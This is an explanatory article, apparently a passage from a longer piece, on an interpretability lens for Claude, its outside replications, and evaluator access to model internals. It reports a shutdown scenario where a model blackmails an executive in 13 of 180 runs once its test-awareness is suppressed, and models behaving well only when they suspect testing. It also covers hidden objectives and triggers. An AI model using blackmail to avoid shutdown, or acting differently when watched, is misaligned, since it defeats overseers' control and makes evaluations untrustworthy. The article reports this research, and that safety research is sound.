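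These readings involve no interventions, so they can only suggest what an investigator should test next. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the study, and *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains their responses. One of them, Neel Nanda, wrote TransformerLens and now leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He considers the lens useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them, and suspects that using it to monitor for hidden deception would produce many false positives.

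Gurnee and colleagues did intervene on Sonnet 4.5 in an experiment. In a fictional scenario, the model reads emails showing that an executive who plans to shut the model down that day is having an affair. The unmodified model wrote in 71% of runs that the scenario was a test, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers removed the lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

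Nanda notes that the removal may only have stopped the model from writing those words. What the model writes affects what it does next, so the result might show little about whether it recognized a test without saying so. He still expects some real effect, because the unmodified model did not attempt blackmail in any of the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. At the later rate of 7%, the chance of seeing no attempts in those runs would have been about 2%.

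The size of the effect is less certain. Removing an equal number of unrelated lens vectors from Sonnet 4.5 would show whether this result has the same problem as UK AISI's reported steering of GLM-5.

The researchers also applied the lens to the model that Marks and colleagues had given to their four teams, which had a hidden objective. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of replies, even to unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared there in a model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens didn't find them in the model that had it. Nanda was impressed but shared the doubt about whether results on planted objectives carry over to real models.

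### What outsiders have reproduced

Anthropic gave Nanda an advance draft, and he repeated several experiments with two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They fitted the lens on 25 prompts of 128 tokens. For each prompt, the Jacobian has one row for each of the 5,120 numbers in the model's residual vectors, and each row takes a backward pass. The 25 prompts therefore took about 128,000 backward passes, compared with 5.1 million for 1,000 prompts.

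| Finding on Claude | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
| --- | --- |
| Swapping a concept changes what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| The lens vectors fall into early, middle and late groups of layers | Four or five overlapping groups, less distinct than in Claude |
| The model can hold a concept in mind when told to | Moderate success |
| Concepts used in multilingual tasks can be read and swapped | Reproduced |
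| Swapping the intermediate step changes the answer to a two-step question | Some effect, but swapping the answer itself always worked better |

The last row matters most because it leaves Claude as the main evidence for the two-step claim, and outsiders can't rerun that experiment on Claude. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, which was part of the evidence that the model used the concept. Qwen did not show this difference. Nanda suggests that the questions Qwen could answer were not hard enough, so this may be a weakness of the test.

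A blog post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports worse results for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested, and at the first seven it ranked the correct answer below 1,000th place. Lack of data is probably not the reason, because increasing the fitting data from 30 to 150 sequences made almost no difference, and Nanda's team got usable results from 25 prompts. The failure doesn't contradict the findings on Claude, because Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether small models have a similar workspace.

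Many more models are now available for such tests. Anthropic announced the study on 6 July in *A global workspace in language models* (2026). By 10 July, the interpretability site Neuronpedia offered the lens for 12 models, including versions of Gemma, Llama, gpt-oss and Qwen (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Welcome to the J-Space*). *jspace lenses* provides fitted lenses for five open models and credits Anthropic's published reference implementation. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* includes a lens for a Qwen model with 122 billion weights.

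Using a fitted lens takes one matrix multiplication per layer and no gradients. Researchers could therefore apply one to residual vectors from a serving engine such as vLLM, even though fitting a lens there would be difficult.

### What outside evaluators receive

Companies let some outside organisations test models before release, but seldom give them the access that Anthropic's own researchers have. Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that evaluators often get only black-box access, sometimes with the model's reasoning. Evaluators also receive little technical information and have days rather than weeks to test the models.

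Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra in 2026. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they will meet their obligations under EU law, sets a minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations. Apollo and UK AISI both based their findings about GPT-6 Astra on its actions and written reasoning.

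Some arrangements have gone further. METR, which evaluates the abilities of AI systems, had access to reasoning text for a 2025 evaluation of an OpenAI model. OpenAI also gave METR a statement that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. A developer can easily give such a statement without revealing secrets, but METR could not check it without seeing the results.

The Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not define what that means in practice. It refers to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes, which Charnock and colleagues match to their three access levels. They equate best practice with AL1, the black-box level, so under their interpretation a company could meet that standard without giving evaluators access to any activations. They consider AL1 suitable for a minor update, and suggest AL2 for a large gain in capability and AL3,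 the only level with full access to activations and gradients, for a step change.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Working inside a company makes it easier to ask questions and see documents, but it does not by itself give evaluators access to a model's internals. For example, an evaluator working at Anthropic who could only chat with the model could not have run the spider experiment.

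Outsiders can also propose experiments for the company to run. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, corresponded with Anthropic while the study was still changing. They asked for a test of whether concepts enter the workspace suddenly or gradually. Anthropic later added one that gave Claude mixtures of two country names' embeddings. In the early layers, activations followed the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, they jumped to one country or the other. The company doesn't have to expose the model's internals this way, but outsiders have to trust it to run the test properly and report unwelcome results.

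### Why evaluators want more

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box tests are unreliable for finding hidden triggers, because nobody can try every possible input. If the trigger is one particular sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{25}$ possible sequences to test. With gradients, an evaluator can search for a change to the activations that produces the bad behaviour without first finding the text that triggers it. This can cause false alarms, because real text might never produce those activations.

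Fine-tuning can show whether a model that refuses or fails a dangerous task could perform it after a little training. Charnock and colleagues add that deeper access and more time can prevent evaluators from overstating a danger, by letting them investigate an alarming result before reporting it.

The results from Pando and AuditBench weaken the general claim that internal access improves an audit. The case for internal access is stronger when a model may behave well only because it suspects a test. Apollo raised this concern about Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception before it tested Astra. An evaluator with only text access can make the test more realistic, while one with access to activations can also try to suppress the model's suspicion, as Anthropic did in the blackmail scenario, and see what the model does.

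Outside access would also let outsiders check a company's claims about its own models. Anthropic chose which Claude transcripts to analyse and which to publish. Its study reports failures and limitations, but no outsider can examine the transcripts it left out.

### Objections and proposed safeguards

The most serious danger is theft of the weights. Structured access, which Charnock and colleagues trace to Bucknall and Trager (2023) and others, keeps the weights on the company's servers and lets outsiders work through a controlled interface. NDIF already works this way for open models, but a company with secret weights would also have to limit which activations leave its servers.

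For example, a company could run the J-lens itself and return only the top 25 words at each position, or accept an instruction such as "replace 'spider' with 'ant' in these layers" and return the model's answer. An evaluator could then repeat some of the main experiments on Claude without receiving any residual vectors. This would be much less flexible than full access, because the evaluator could use only the methods the company had built into the interface.

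Secure enclaves, or protected computing environments, could let an evaluator run private tests on a private model without either side seeing the other's material. According to Charnock and colleagues, current versions require all parties to be online at the same time, and they probably need to become more efficient before companies can use them reliably at scale. Cai and colleagues measured a small slowdown, but they used one GPU and a simpler task, certifying which model was running.

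A second worry is that evaluators could learn trade secrets, such as a model's hidden size or how a company selects its training data. People who work with several companies might pass on know-how without meaning to. Other industries commonly guard against this with confidentiality agreements, on-site reading rooms and accounts that expire. OpenAI has already relied on Carlini and colleagues to keep GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden size secret. But a broad confidentiality agreement could stop an evaluator from reporting a danger.

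Evaluators could also misuse what they receive. A model without safety training might help someone plan a cyberattack, and a list of weaknesses in a company's filters would help people evade them. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving each person only the access they need and recording what they do. Logs can't undo a leak, but they can help a company identify misuse afterwards.

Building the safeguards and supporting the evaluators takes staff time. A single contact person and a common standard for evaluations would reduce the work. Longer tests can also delay a release, and if the developer keeps changing the model in the meantime, evaluators may spend 20 days on a checkpoint that differs from the one the public gets.

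Charnock and colleagues conclude that companies can probably manage these problems, partly because other industries do. The comparison is convincing for documents and visits but less so for activations, because enough activations can reveal a model's weights, and a bank takes no similar risk when it shows an auditor its accounts.

### Open models as stand-ins

Researchers without access to a closed model can study an open one instead. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models were about four months behind the closed frontier in capability. But even an open model that matches a closed one in capability may work differently inside, just as the Clock and Pizza networks performed modular addition in different ways.

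Gurnee and colleagues found different internals in versions of one Claude model from before and after post-training. Both versions read a message from a user who had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and was no longer in pain. At the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" in the post-trained model, but "pain", "now" and "feels" in the earlier version, even though the two gave similar replies. If post-training can change this much inside one model, similar benchmark scores are a poor reason to expect the same internals in Claude and Qwen, which differ in architecture, data and training.

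Results also differed within the Claude family. Removing the strongest lens vectors made Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 describe experiences in more mechanical language while still writing coherently. The smaller Haiku 4.5's writing became incoherent before any such change appeared, so a researcher who had studied only Haiku would have missed the effect.

Differences in vocabulary can also make models appear to differ. The J-lens can identify only concepts that have their own token, and Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases. Nanda's group found that phrases such as 什么意思 ("what meaning") appeared when Qwen read an ambiguous sentence, and that suppressing them seemed to make Qwen worse at identifying the kind of text it was reading. Claude might represent the same idea without having a token for it. The lens would then detect it only in Qwen, even if both models used it in the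 same way.

Methods transfer from open to closed models more easily than findings do. Outsiders can develop a technique on open models, measure how often it gives false alarms, and give the code to a company to run on its own model. A finding is more likely to transfer if it holds across several unrelated model families. A mechanism found in Gemma, Llama, gpt-oss and Qwen is more likely to exist in Claude than one found only in Qwen, but someone still has to look inside Claude to confirm it. Nanda judged the J-lens promising enough to try on Gemini, which his team at Google DeepMind can do but outside researchers can't.
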